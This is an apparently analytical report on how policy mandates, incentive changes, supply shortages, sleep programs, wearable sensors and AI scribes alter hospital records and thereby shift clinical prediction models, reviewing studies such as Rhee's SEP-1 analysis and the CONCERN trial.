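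### Lactate testing and deaths around October 2015

Rhee and colleagues studied 117,510 adults with suspected sepsis at 114 US hospitals between October 2013 and December 2017. Patients qualified if, within 24 hours of arrival, they had a blood-culture order, at least two signs of inflammation (such as fever or a fast heart rate), and at least one sign of a failing organ (such as low blood pressure or high creatinine).

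SEP-1 also accepts a lactate above 2.0 as a sign of a failing organ. Rhee and colleagues left it out because lactate testing was becoming more common, which would have brought milder cases into the study. Suppose 1,000 patients qualify by other signs, and 200 of them die. Another 500 have a raised lactate as their only sign, and their risk of death is 8 percent. If clinicians test half of those 500, mortality among all the patients who qualify is 17.6 percent. If they test 80 percent, it falls to 16.6 percent, even though the same people die.

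| | October 2013 to September 2015 | January 2016 to December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate measured within 24 hours | 61.9% | 77.9% |
| Median of patients' highest lactate, mmol/L | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Median of patients' highest creatinine, mg/dL | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Median of patients' lowest systolic blood pressure, mm Hg | 85 | 85 |
| Died in hospital | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Left for hospice (end-of-life care) | 6.3% | 7.2% |
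| Died in hospital or left for hospice | 20.3% | 20.4% |

Testing rose by 16 percentage points, while creatinine, blood pressure and the combined outcome barely changed. This is good evidence that the record changed without a matching change in patients. The study's definition still requires a blood-culture order, which SEP-1 also encourages, so milder cases could have entered the sample. But a large influx of them would probably have changed the other measurements too.

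Barbash, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment Patterns and Clinical Outcomes After the Introduction of the Medicare Sepsis*, found a similar pattern in 54,225 hospital encounters at 11 hospitals of one Pittsburgh health system. Two years after SEP-1 began, lactate measurement within three hours of sepsis onset was 23.7 percentage points higher. Repeat measurement within six hours rose by 17.4 points (summarized in Su and Shah, 2021, *Sepsis performance measure implementation not associated with clinical outcomes improvement*). Antibiotic use within three hours rose by only 4.7 points, and mortality changed by 0.1 points (confidence interval −0.9 to 1.1). Some of the rise in three-hour testing may come from tests that clinicians would otherwise have ordered later in the day, but earlier tests, like extra ones, change the inputs to a model that uses the hour of an order.

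The two studies agree about lactate and mortality, but Barbash cautioned that his hospitals had long worked on sepsis and might already have made the improvements that SEP-1 could bring elsewhere (McGowan Institute for Regenerative Medicine's *Federal Policy to Reduce Sepsis Deaths Mostly Ineffective*). Rhee's 114 hospitals were more varied, and 73 of them were non-teaching.

### Separating SEP-1 from earlier trends

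The 16-point difference is not all due to SEP-1, because testing was already increasing. It stood at 55.1 percent in the last quarter of 2013, well below the average for the two years before the measure. To allow for this, Rhee and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and looks for a departure from it. In simplified form, their model is

log-odds of testing = a + b × quarter + c × after + d × (quarter × after),

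where "after" is 1 once SEP-1 has begun and 0 before. With quarters counted from the start of SEP-1, b is the earlier trend, c is an immediate jump and d is a change in the trend. Rhee and colleagues also adjusted for age, vital signs and laboratory results. They found no sign of a changed trend, and the full model estimated the jump too imprecisely to distinguish it from zero. When they dropped d, the jump was statistically significant, with an odds ratio of 1.34 (95 percent confidence interval 1.04 to 1.74). If 70 percent of patients would have had the test anyway, that odds ratio raises the share to about 76 percent. Much of the 16-point difference may therefore belong to the earlier trend.

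A time series of this kind can show that testing jumped at a particular time by more than its earlier trend predicts. It cannot establish what would have happened without SEP-1, because that requires assuming the old trend would have continued. It also cannot separate the effects of two events with the same date. US hospitals switched to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015, the month SEP-1 began, so either change could have caused a sudden failure of a model based on codes. This is less of a problem for the testing result, because new codes are unlikely to have increased lactate testing.

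Hospitals may also prepare early or react late, which spreads the jump over time. Rhee and colleagues repeated the analysis with a year-long transition period and got similar results. Most of their hospitals did not report data in every quarter, so a change in which hospitals reported could have looked like a change in testing. The jump remained among the 26 that reported every quarter, with an odds ratio of 1.62. Neither the Pittsburgh study nor Rhee's had a comparison group of hospitals exempt from the measure.

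### The order and its result after the mandate

When a mandate adds tests, a test order becomes a weaker sign of a clinician's concern, as the earlier arithmetic showed. A hypothetical example with measured testing rates and invented risks illustrates the size of this change for SEP-1. Of 1,000 patients with suspected sepsis, 200 die. Before the measure, clinicians test 620, of whom 25 percent die, and leave 380 untested, of whom about 12 percent die. Afterwards they test 780, and the 160 extra patients have the same 12 percent risk of death as the rest of the previously untested group.

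The risk among tested patients falls from 25 to 22 percent. A model that uses only whether an order exists would predict 221 deaths instead of 200, and its AUROC would fall from 0.60 to 0.56. The loss is modest, partly because everyone in the example has suspected sepsis and most already had the test. The damage could be greater where testing was rarer. *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management Bundle* summarises a study by Han and colleagues in Chicago, mostly from before SEP-1. Staff measured lactate within the required window for 79 percent of emergency patients with sepsis but only 32 percent of those on ordinary wards, so a mandate leaves room for many more new orders on the wards.

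A model that learned the risk of death from the lactate value may remain correct after SEP-1. This would be true if, for example, a patient with a lactate of 5 had a 40 percent risk of death whether a worried physician or an order set prompted the test. The nearly constant median lactate in Rhee's study is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because that would require death rates at each lactate value before and after SEP-1. The median was also calculated from each patient's highest value. Repeat tests give more chances to record a high value, which could hide a fall in first values. A model that uses the highest value as an input would have the same problem.

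Prompt care can also indicate a simple case. In *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, a study of 590 patients, SEP-1-compliant care was associated with lower mortality until researchers adjusted for complications such as septic shock, impaired mental status and other acute illnesses. A model might learn that a completed bundle means low risk. If a new order set then helped staff complete the bundle for complicated patients too, the model would underestimate their risk.

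The outcome label also shifted around SEP-1. Deaths in hospital fell by 0.8 percentage points, while hospice discharges rose by 0.9 points. A model that correctly predicted the average rate of hospital death before SEP-1 would have overpredicted it by about 6 percent afterward, even though the combined rate of hospital death and hospice discharge was unchanged. Rhee and colleagues describe the move to hospice as a national trend, so SEP-1 may not have caused it.

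The difference is larger if a developer uses SEP-1's own definition as the label. Among 198,494 hospital encounters in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 1.2 percent met that definition and 2.9 percent met Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on organ failure. The encounters came from one six-month period, so the comparison does not test a model before and after SEP-1 began. Neither Rhee and colleagues nor Barbash and colleagues ran a prediction model in their studies.

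### The withdrawal of incentives in English general practice

The National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework in 2004 to pay UK general practices for meeting quality indicators. In 2014 it stopped paying for some indicators and kept paying for others, which allows a comparison that the SEP-1 studies lack. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 12 withdrawn indicators and 6 retained ones from 2010 to 2017, in the electronic records of 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients.

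Recorded performance fell immediately on all 12 withdrawn indicators and changed little on the 6 retained ones. New record software or a general decline in record-keeping would probably have affected both sets, so the withdrawal is the most likely cause. The comparison wasn't randomised, and officials may have withdrawn indicators that would have declined anyway, but that would hardly explain a sudden fall on all 12.

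A university press release by Isles (2018), *Removal of GP incentives associated with decline in quality of care*, gives changes after three years:

| Withdrawn indicator | Source of the entry | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice, high blood pressure | Clinician | −71.6 |
| Advice before pregnancy, epilepsy | Clinician | −65.9 |
| Seizure-free status, epilepsy | Clinician | −53.6 |
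| Long-term blood sugar test, serious mental illness | Laboratory | −37.5 |
| Cholesterol control, stroke | Laboratory | −16.8 |
| Cholesterol control, coronary heart disease | Laboratory | −10.1 |
| Thyroid test, underactive thyroid | Laboratory | −9.2 |

A physician can advise a patient to exercise without recording it, but a laboratory result usually enters the record automatically. Minchin and colleagues therefore attribute part of the decline to documentation, but see the fall in laboratory testing as evidence that care changed too. Roland, one of the investigators, urged particular caution about the large falls in recorded advice and recorded seizure-free status.

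The source of an entry doesn't fully predict how far recording falls after an incentive is withdrawn. Smoking status also depends on someone recording it, yet it fell by only 5.8 points in the first year, less than any other withdrawn indicator. Practices were still paid for recording advice on quitting to patients with chronic illness, which may have kept them recording smoking status. Blood sugar tests in people with serious mental illness fell much further than thyroid tests, perhaps because practices stopped inviting those patients for check-ups. If patients without a recent test count as uncontrolled, recorded cholesterol control can fall when testing falls, even if no one's cholesterol rises.

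The larger these falls are, the more they distort a model's predictions, as two invented models illustrate. Each uses one entry, which 800 of 1,000 patients have before the withdrawal. Patients with the entry have a 5 percent risk of admission, and those without it have a 10 percent risk because they seldom attend, which makes 60 admissions in total. If the entry is lifestyle advice and its recording falls by 62 percentage points, as it did in the first year, 180 patients still have it and the old model predicts 91 admissions. If the entry is a thyroid test and testing falls by 12 percentage points, the old model predicts 66. Both examples assume that the patients' health stays the same, which is less certain for the thyroid test, since a missed test can leave an illness poorly treated.

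Minchin and colleagues did not test a prediction model either. BMJ Group's *Financial incentives alone are no magic bullet to improve quality, say researchers* describes a later BMJ study, which also found that initial gains seemed to reverse when the payments stopped. A model might therefore need updating both when payments start and when they stop.

### The 2024 shortage of blood-culture bottles

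Tests can also become scarce for reasons unrelated to patients or payments. In June 2024 the manufacturer of the widely used BACTEC blood-culture bottles announced a shortage and expected supply to fall by half (Hudson, Rodriguez Nava and colleagues, 2025, *Effective mitigation of blood culture bottle shortage with diagnostic stewardship interventions*). In a poll by Green, Ryder and colleagues (2025, *Turning Crisis into Opportunity*), 129 of 202 US respondents said their hospital had limited cultures available.

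Penn Medicine restricted blood cultures to one set of bottles per patient every 24 hours, down from the recommended two or three (Ladines-Lim, Cressman and colleagues, 2026, *Outcomes Associated with the 2024 Blood Culture Shortage at a Large Academic*). This limit mainly affects a model that counts sets, and may have little effect on one that uses only whether a culture was ordered. At the Japanese hospital in *Short Supply-Driven Modifications to Blood Culture Practice and Their Clinical Impact*, clinicians also deferred some cultures, and weekly submissions fell significantly. If they skipped cultures mainly for the patients they were least worried about, the remaining orders would have become stronger signs of illness.

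*Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds* (Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 740 cases with sepsis codes at two Nebraska hospitals from 2022 to 2024. SEP-1 compliance fell from 51.1 percent before the shortage to 41.1 percent during it. The share of cases without a culture within 24 hours after antibiotics rose from 0.8 percent (5 of 628) to 9.8 percent (11 of 112). All of these patients had clinical evidence of sepsis, so a model that treated a missing culture as a sign of low suspicion would have been wrong about them. The sample is small, and Ryder and colleagues did no formal trend analysis.

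The shortage may have affected patients as well as records. Ryder and colleagues cite a hospital network that cut cultures by more than 20 percent without a significant change in sepsis deaths. But *Changes in observed bloodstream infection epidemiology during a single-set blood culture restriction* cites earlier data from its investigators' institution, where restrictions were associated with delayed antibiotics and possibly worse mortality trends. If delays harmed patients, some of a model's errors during the shortage would reflect real changes in risk.

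Culture results, unlike lactate values under SEP-1, could also change in meaning during a shortage. *Diagnostic disruption during a blood culture bottle shortage*, an Indian study, found that substitute bottles detected fewer microbes, took longer and had more contamination, so a negative culture was weaker evidence that the patient had no infection. The label would also have changed for a model trained to predict positive cultures. These shortage studies measured testing, results and patient outcomes, but none reported running a fixed prediction model across the shortage.

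### SEP-1's current role in payment

SEP-1 remains in force, and the Quality Reporting Center (2026) announced a webinar in May on version 5.18a of its specifications. Hospitals that don't submit the required quality data lose a quarter of their annual payment increase, according to Coronis Health's *2026 IPPS Final Rule*. The penalty is for failing to report, so a hospital with a poor SEP-1 score could still avoid it.

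Medicare has since tied the score itself to hospitals' payments through the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, as Ford et al. (2025) explain in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*. The program withholds 2 percent of base operating payments and redistributes the money according to performance. At the fiscal year 2026 operating rate of $6,753, it withholds about $135 for an admission of average weight, across all its measures combined. Ford et al. also note that six professional societies recommended replacing SEP-1 with outcome measures.

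For fiscal year 2027, CMS added no measures to the purchasing program, according to McDermott+'s *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule*. The American Hospital Association reports that CMS did adopt a measure of readmission after sepsis in a separate program, with an extra year before it affects payment.

Outcome measures may also create incentives to test. CDC's *Adult Community-Onset (CO) Sepsis Standardized Mortality Ratio (SMR)* is a ratio of observed to expected deaths that also counts hospice discharges, and its risk model includes lactate. If the model treated a missing lactate as normal, a hospital that tested more patients would find more high values, and its ratio would improve, as it does when coders add comorbidities.

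## Trials that change or use the frequency of vital-sign checks

Nurses measure vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation) far more often than physicians order lactate tests. Each value reflects the patient's physiology, but the number and timing of readings depend on ward schedules and nurses' judgement. Some hospitals now cancel overnight checks so that patients can sleep, while others attach sensors that measure continuously. If a model uses the number of readings to predict risk, its predictions could fall after the first change and rise after the second, even though the patients are the same.

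### How a nurse's worry enters the data

At the London hospital in *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, staff routinely check vital signs every four to six hours. A nurse who is worried about a patient checks sooner. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of changes nurses notice, such as a patient turning paler while needing slightly more oxygen, or blood pressure taking longer to recover after the nurse turns the patient in bed.

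Some chart entries are stronger signs than others that a nurse is worried. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, point out that breathing rate is the only vital sign that hospital staff measure by hand in patients who are not on a ventilator, so an extra entry takes deliberate effort. Nurses also add comments to oxygen readings, typically to alert the physician that they keep adjusting the oxygen supply to keep the reading normal. A model that used only the reading would receive a normal value, such as 95 percent, for a patient who is getting worse.

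As with the repeated lactate tests described earlier, a model can infer this worry from the number of readings and the time since the last one. It can also use values carried forward between readings. If nurses check one patient at midnight and then not until 4 a.m., the midnight heart rate repeats each hour as a flat line, while the heart rate of a patient checked hourly varies slightly. A model can learn to associate a flat line with low risk because nurses checked low-risk patients less often.

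In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) measured how well the number of vital-sign entries predicts death or cardiac arrest. They used records of 63,285 patients from intensive care units at 208 US hospitals, and looked at the 24 hours that ended 12 hours before each patient died, had a cardiac arrest or went home alive. Patients who died or had an arrest averaged 37.5 heart-rate entries in that window, while those who went home alive averaged 24.7.

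They compared the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), which adds points for abnormal vital signs, with a model built on counts of entries and with a model that used both.

| Inputs | AUROC | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign values (MEWS) | 0.67 | 12% |
| Counts of entries | 0.67 | 19% |
| Both | 0.71 | 26% |

Using both the values and the counts reduced the number of false alarms for each correct one from about seven under MEWS to about three, so the two evidently carry different information. But the study's design favoured the counts in two ways. Wan and colleagues fitted the count model's weights to the data but used MEWS with its standard points. Also, the window for survivors fell just before discharge, when nurses had probably already begun to check them less often.

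### Programs that cut overnight checks

Najafi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial of software that identifies patients who can skip overnight vital-sign checks. According to The Hospitalist's *Using a Real-Time Prediction Algorithm to Improve Sleep in the Hospital*, the software used each patient's vital signs to predict whether the overnight readings would be normal. If normal readings were very likely, the record system notified the physician, who could cancel the checks.

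Scaletta, a hospital physician who summarized the results, reports that the intervention changed the number of night-time checks and lengthened the opportunity for sleep by about 23 minutes, from 4.57 to 4.95 hours. In each group, 5 percent of patients moved to intensive care (49 with the software and 47 without). The software group had two emergency calls for cardiac or respiratory arrest, and the other group had nine. Eleven calls are too few to show that skipping checks prevents arrests, but there was no sign of harm.

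Because the trial assigned patients at random, the two groups should have been equally ill. The trial is therefore stronger evidence than the billing studies that a record can change without a matching change in patients. Researchers could use the same design to test a prediction model by running one fixed model on both groups and attributing any systematic difference in its predictions to the intervention.

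SIESTA, a broader program at the University of Chicago, enrolled 1,083 patients, according to Healio's *EHR-based sleep intervention reduces nighttime disruptions* (2019). In interviews, they named overnight vital-sign checks, medication and blood draws as the main barriers to sleep. *Effectiveness of SIESTA on Objective and Subjective Metrics of Nighttime Hospital Sleep* describes two 18-room units. Both had physician education and "nudges" in the record software, but only one also trained nurses and encouraged them to protect patients' sleep. So two neighbouring units with the same physicians and software can have different checking habits, and a model without the unit as an input would treat the difference in checking as a difference in illness.

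Other programs change the timing of entries:

- At a children's hospital in Virginia, Lee, Savage and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeping Safely! A Quality Improvement Project to Minimize Nighttime Interruptions*, replaced the usual 4 a.m. check with a passive one for about 420 low-risk patients and moved their routine blood draws from 4 a.m. to midnight or 6 a.m. A blood test at 4 a.m. would then be a stronger sign of worry than before.
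- In *Improving sleep in ICUs through real-time sleep monitoring*, nurses postponed rounds while a monitor showed that the patient was asleep, so the hour of a check depended partly on when the patient woke.
- NEJM Journal Watch describes a Dutch trial in six hospital departments that delayed the early-morning nursing round as part of a wider sleep program.
- Sunderrajan, Cursio and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized trial of I‐SLEEP*, tested whether educating patients to speak up for their own sleep reduces disruptions. Where it does, a missing reading may mean that the patient was assertive.

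Cancelling a check can also affect treatment. *Recent Evidence on Factors and Potential Interventions Affecting Patient Sleep* summarizes a study of 354 stable children on a surgical service. Overnight monitoring found at least one abnormal reading in 62 percent and led to an intervention, usually medication, in 58 percent. Only 1.4 percent moved to intensive care. The review concludes that routine night checks have limited value for such patients compared with the sleep they disrupt. But if checks led to interventions in more than half of the children, pausing the checks would remove drug entries as well as readings from the record, and some of those drugs may have helped.

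The effect on a model depends on which patients lose their checks. In a hypothetical ward of 100 patients, 10 will deteriorate. If nurses check everyone at 2 a.m., whether a patient has a check doesn't help predict deterioration. If a sleep program then cancels the check for 60 of the 90 stable patients and 1 of the other 10, 39 patients will still have one. Of those 39, 9 will deteriorate (23 percent), compared with 1 of the 61 without a check (1.6 percent). The presence of a check would now be a useful predictor for a model trained on this ward. But at a hospital that checks everyone, the model would predict a 23 percent risk for every patient, when the true average is 10 percent.

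### The same night under three schedules

Wearable sensors instead increase the number of readings. In the London trial, 200 surgical patients were to wear a wrist sensor for pulse and oxygen and a chest sensor for breathing, while staff continued their usual checks. Checks every four to six hours produce four to six readings a day, whereas a sensor that stores one reading a minute produces 1,440. Sensors also run whether or not a nurse is worried, so the time between readings no longer reflects the nurse's concern.

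An invented patient has a heart rate of 82 at 8 p.m., 88 at midnight, 74 at 4 a.m. and 76 at 7 a.m. At 2:10 a.m. he walks to the bathroom, and his heart rate stays above 110 for six minutes, peaking at 118. At 7 a.m. the software calculates a model's inputs from the previous 12 hours. The overnight pause cancels the checks at midnight and 4 a.m.

| | Four-hourly checks | Overnight pause | One reading a minute |
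|---|---|---|---|
| Number of readings | 3 | 1 | 720 |
| Time since the last reading | 3 hours | 11 hours | Under a minute |
| Latest value, carried forward to 7 a.m. | 74 | 82 | 76 |
| Maximum heart rate | 88 | 82 | 118 |

The patient's night is the same in all three columns. Adding readings to an existing set can raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. If nurses took n readings at random moments in the 12 hours, the probability that at least one of them fell within the six-minute rise would be

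1 − (1 − 6/720)ⁿ.

That gives a 0.8 percent chance of recording the rise with one reading, 2.5 percent with three and 9.6 percent with twelve. Minute-by-minute monitoring is certain to record it. MEWS gives two points for a heart rate between 111 and 129, so a version that used the overnight maximum would give this patient two points whenever the rise was recorded, even though going to the bathroom caused it. An average would be much less sensitive to the number of readings.

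The count can distort a prediction even more. Suppose a model trained under four-hourly checks calculates risk with the logistic formula, where z = −5 + 0.3 × (number of readings). It gives the patient a risk of 1.6 percent with three readings and 0.9 percent with one. With 720 readings, the risk is practically 100 percent, an error that the hospital would notice at once. If the software instead stored one sensor reading an hour, the count would be 12 and the predicted risk 20 percent. This error would be harder to spot, because hourly checks by a worried nurse would produce the same count.

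### How CONCERN uses nurses' entries

The CONCERN early-warning system deliberately uses these habits to predict deterioration. Its name stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). A team led from Columbia University developed it with colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston. The National Institute of Nursing Research began funding the project in 2017, according to Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. The developers had earlier studied how nurses' optional entries relate to cardiac arrest and death.

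Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues argue for modelling nurses' concern partly because co-workers rarely read the comments that nurses write beside the vital signs about what worries them. Hospitals could instead ask nurses to rate their worry, and *The fifth vital sign?*, a Mayo Clinic study, found that a simple worry score predicts deterioration accurately. But Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues point out that such scores add to nurses' paperwork, whereas CONCERN uses what nurses already enter.

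The version of the model in their 2021 paper ignores the values of the vital signs. It uses:

- how often nurses recorded each vital sign or commented on it
- whether they took all five vital signs together or only one
- whether they gave an as-needed drug, withheld a scheduled one or wrote a note
- which of 21 topics the notes mentioned, such as an abnormal mental state or general concern
- the month, weekday, hour and time since admission

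The model treats measurements at common and uncommon hours separately. David Albers, one of the developers, said in CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* that tests at certain hours, such as a white-cell count at 2 a.m., were a strong signal in their early work. The system updates each patient's score every hour and shows it to the care team as a green, yellow or red icon. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) set the thresholds so that 2 to 3 percent of patients would have a red icon and 20 to 25 percent a yellow one, as described in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*.

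The developers often say that CONCERN predicts deterioration 42 hours earlier than other systems. This figure comes from comparing likelihoods in past records, where a red CONCERN score was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high MEWS was about an event 6 hours later. It does not mean that CONCERN turned red 42 hours before MEWS rose for each patient.

The outcome label also favours CONCERN in this comparison. It combined death, cardiac arrest and sepsis with two events that clinicians decide on, unplanned transfers to intensive care and calls for a rapid-response team. A nurse who checks a patient every hour is more likely to call the team, so the model partly predicts what worried clinicians will do next. A trial that measures deaths is a better test of whether the warnings help patients.

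### The cluster-randomized trial

*Nature Medicine* published such a trial in April 2025. In the earlier preprint, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues report that they randomly assigned 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States, half to display the CONCERN icon and half to continue usual care. The trial ran for a year in each of two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022, and excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders.

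| | CONCERN units | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Average length of stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |

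The ratio for deaths means that, at any given moment, a patient on a CONCERN unit was about 36 percent less likely to die than a similar patient in usual care. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The preprint reports an 11.2 percent reduction in length of stay, but its ratio and averages both imply 8.6 percent.

NEJM Journal Watch calculates from the two death rates that hospitals would need to treat 250 patients this way to prevent one death. That may be too optimistic, because the usual-care group happened to include 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only 9, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The adjusted ratio takes this into account.

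A more serious concern is that the trial counted a death only if it was the patient's first recorded event. If a patient moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there, that death was not counted. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers on CONCERN units than expected. The same numbers could arise if the icon led clinicians to transfer 100 dying patients who then died in intensive care.

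A follow-up study makes this unlikely. It analyzed 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer and, according to Columbia University's page, found a lower death rate among patients from CONCERN units than among those from usual-care units. An extra 100 dying patients would have raised the CONCERN units' rate. The follow-up does not prove that earlier transfer saved lives, because clinicians who transfer patients sooner may also transfer healthier ones, who would have survived anyway. But together with the randomized comparison, it is good evidence that CONCERN helped patients at these hospitals.

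The usual-care units had no comparable icon, so the trial does not show that nurses' entries make a better warning than vital signs do. A prominent icon based on MEWS might also have prompted physicians to visit patients sooner. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* points out that the benefit of surveillance may depend on how staff communicate and respond to a warning, as well as on the algorithm's accuracy.

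The trial does answer one objection to process signals, that a model that depends on a clinician's suspicion only repeats what someone already knows. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues accept that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk, but the icon is meant to pass that knowledge on to the physicians, who may be on another ward.

### New hospitals and changed routines

The developers trained the model on stays from 2015 to 2019 and tested it during the covid pandemic, when hospitals were short of staff and nurses' habits had probably changed. The benefit suggests that the system tolerated at least that disruption. But the accuracy figures in the preprint come from the development data, so they do not show whether the model's AUROC or calibration changed. The original protocol also included updates to the model between phases of the trial. Neither the trial nor the earlier development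 study deliberately changed the schedule of checks.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other settings, especially countries with different nursing practices. According to the developers' 2021 paper, this is because CONCERN infers nurses' worry from entries beyond what a hospital requires, and requirements vary between and even within institutions. Columbia University's page lists a study that compared nurses' documentation across academic hospitals, community hospitals and rehabilitation centres in one health system with shared record software.

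Two studies outside the trial hospitals had encouraging but limited results. At a rural community hospital, CONCERN's scores agreed with expert chart reviews for 97 percent of 265 patients. The reviewers presumably read the same nurses' entries that the model used, so their reviews were not a fully independent check. In an earlier study of the 208 US hospitals, Wan and colleagues found that models based on documentation patterns also performed well. They trained new models on those hospitals' data, so the study supports the approach but does not show that the original model would work elsewhere without retraining.

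The developers are studying CONCERN at five health systems in a project that runs until January 2027. They have also prepared a toolkit for new sites that includes tools for assessing nursing practice and recalibrating the model.

Sleep programs would be a particular problem for models that distinguish between common and uncommon measurement hours. If a ward cancels routine midnight checks, a midnight reading becomes a sign that a nurse is worried, but a model trained on the old schedule would still treat it as routine. If the ward moves its last evening round to an hour when nurses seldom used to take readings, the model would treat every routine check as a sign of worry.

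Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues predict that with continuous monitoring, nurses will enter fewer values by hand but add more comments to the automatic ones, and they say they will adapt CONCERN to such changes. The comments could preserve much of the signal because nurses still write them. Before connecting sensors to the record, a hospital would still need to make sure that the model's software does not count automatic readings as nurses' checks.

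## Trials and cohort studies of AI scribes

Sensors enter vital signs automatically, and ambient AI scribes write the first draft of the visit note. Much of the note's wording then comes from software that drafts notes for thousands of other patients in the same way.

Use of AI scribes is growing, but many clinicians who have one use it only occasionally. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, cites an American Medical Association survey in which the share of clinicians using AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2026. The share using scribes may be lower, because these figures include coding tools. At the emergency departments in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, half of the 329 clinicians used a scribe between May 2024 and June 2025, but scribes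 drafted only about 8 percent of all notes.

Clinicians also choose which visits to record. Wolfe and Welsh (2026), in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, review a study by Preiksaitis and colleagues of 8,740 visits to an academic emergency department. Clinicians used the scribe for 11.2 percent of the visits, and a tenth of its users accounted for 70.5 percent of the scribed visits. Across emergency departments, Wolfe and Welsh found that use was concentrated among less urgent patients who didn't need an interpreter. The style of a scribed note is therefore a care-process signal. A text model trained in such a department might learn to associate this style with mild cases, and would then underestimate risk once clinicians used the scribe for everyone.

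### Longer histories and shorter emergency notes

Li, Zhou and Blackley (2026) studied 6,026 outpatient notes from before and after Mass General Brigham introduced two scribes, Nuance DAX and Abridge. They compared each clinician's scribed notes with that clinician's earlier ones, so differences between clinicians cannot explain the results, although other changes over time could.

The largest changes were in the history of present illness, the part of the note that describes the patient's current problem. With both products, histories became longer, with longer sentences, less ambiguous words and closer links between sentences. They also became more predictable, as measured by perplexity. For a text of N words, where a language model gives the first word the probability p₁, the second p₂ and so on,

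perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Perplexity is 20 if the model gives every word that actually comes next a probability of 1 in 20, and 10 if it gives each a probability of 1 in 10. The lower perplexity of the scribed histories means that they followed more regular patterns. Changes to the assessment and plan, where the clinician gives diagnoses and next steps, were smaller and less consistent, probably because much of that section was already templated. The size and kind of change also depended on the vendor and the clinician's role and specialty.

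An outpatient study by Duggan and colleagues, which Wolfe and Welsh summarize, found that notes became 20.6 percent longer with DAX. At that rate, a 500-token note would grow to 603 tokens. A model that processes only the first 512 tokens would cover all of the original note but leave out the last 91 tokens of the longer one, which often contain the plan.

In the emergency department that Preiksaitis and colleagues studied, AI-scribed notes were shorter than standard ones, and clinicians spent 28 percent less time on documentation during their shifts. Some of this difference may arise because the scribed cases were milder and needed shorter notes. The effect also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. In an emergency medicine pilot by Morey and colleagues, physicians wrote significantly more of the note themselves with the AI than with human scribes.

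### What clinicians change in the drafts

Two studies at the University of California, Irvine compared AI drafts with the notes that clinicians signed. They show which parts of a draft clinicians keep, but not how the final note differs from one the clinician would have typed without a scribe.

In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 71,173 pairs of draft and final sections from 34,726 visits. They used a dictionary that links lay expressions to clinical ones, such as "high blood pressure" to "hypertension". Editing reduced the number of lay terms by 28.1 percent and clinical terms by 29.1 percent.

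In Cho and colleagues' study, clinicians mainly shortened the drafts. Lay terms made up 45.8 percent of the terms counted in the drafts and 46.1 percent in the final notes. For the notes as a whole, these totals don't support the paper's conclusion that clinicians consistently moved the text towards clinical terminology. Only about 1 percent of the lay terms removed were directly translated, and some of these changes, such as "therapy" to "treatment", have little clinical meaning. A word-count model trained on "hypertension" would therefore often receive "high blood pressure" instead, while a pipeline that maps both to one concept would still work.

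Clinicians also differ in how much of the draft they keep. Of 207 clinicians with enough notes to classify, 175 edited moderately and 28 cut heavily, removing an average of 133 lay terms per section. The other 4 made no changes to the terms that Cho and colleagues counted. Two patients who said the same things to different physicians could therefore have very different notes, even if both physicians used the same scribe.

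Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied hedging terms, words such as "likely" and "may" that express uncertainty. They analysed 62,811 pairs of sections from two vendors' products. Where clinicians replaced wording, they removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards uncertainty.

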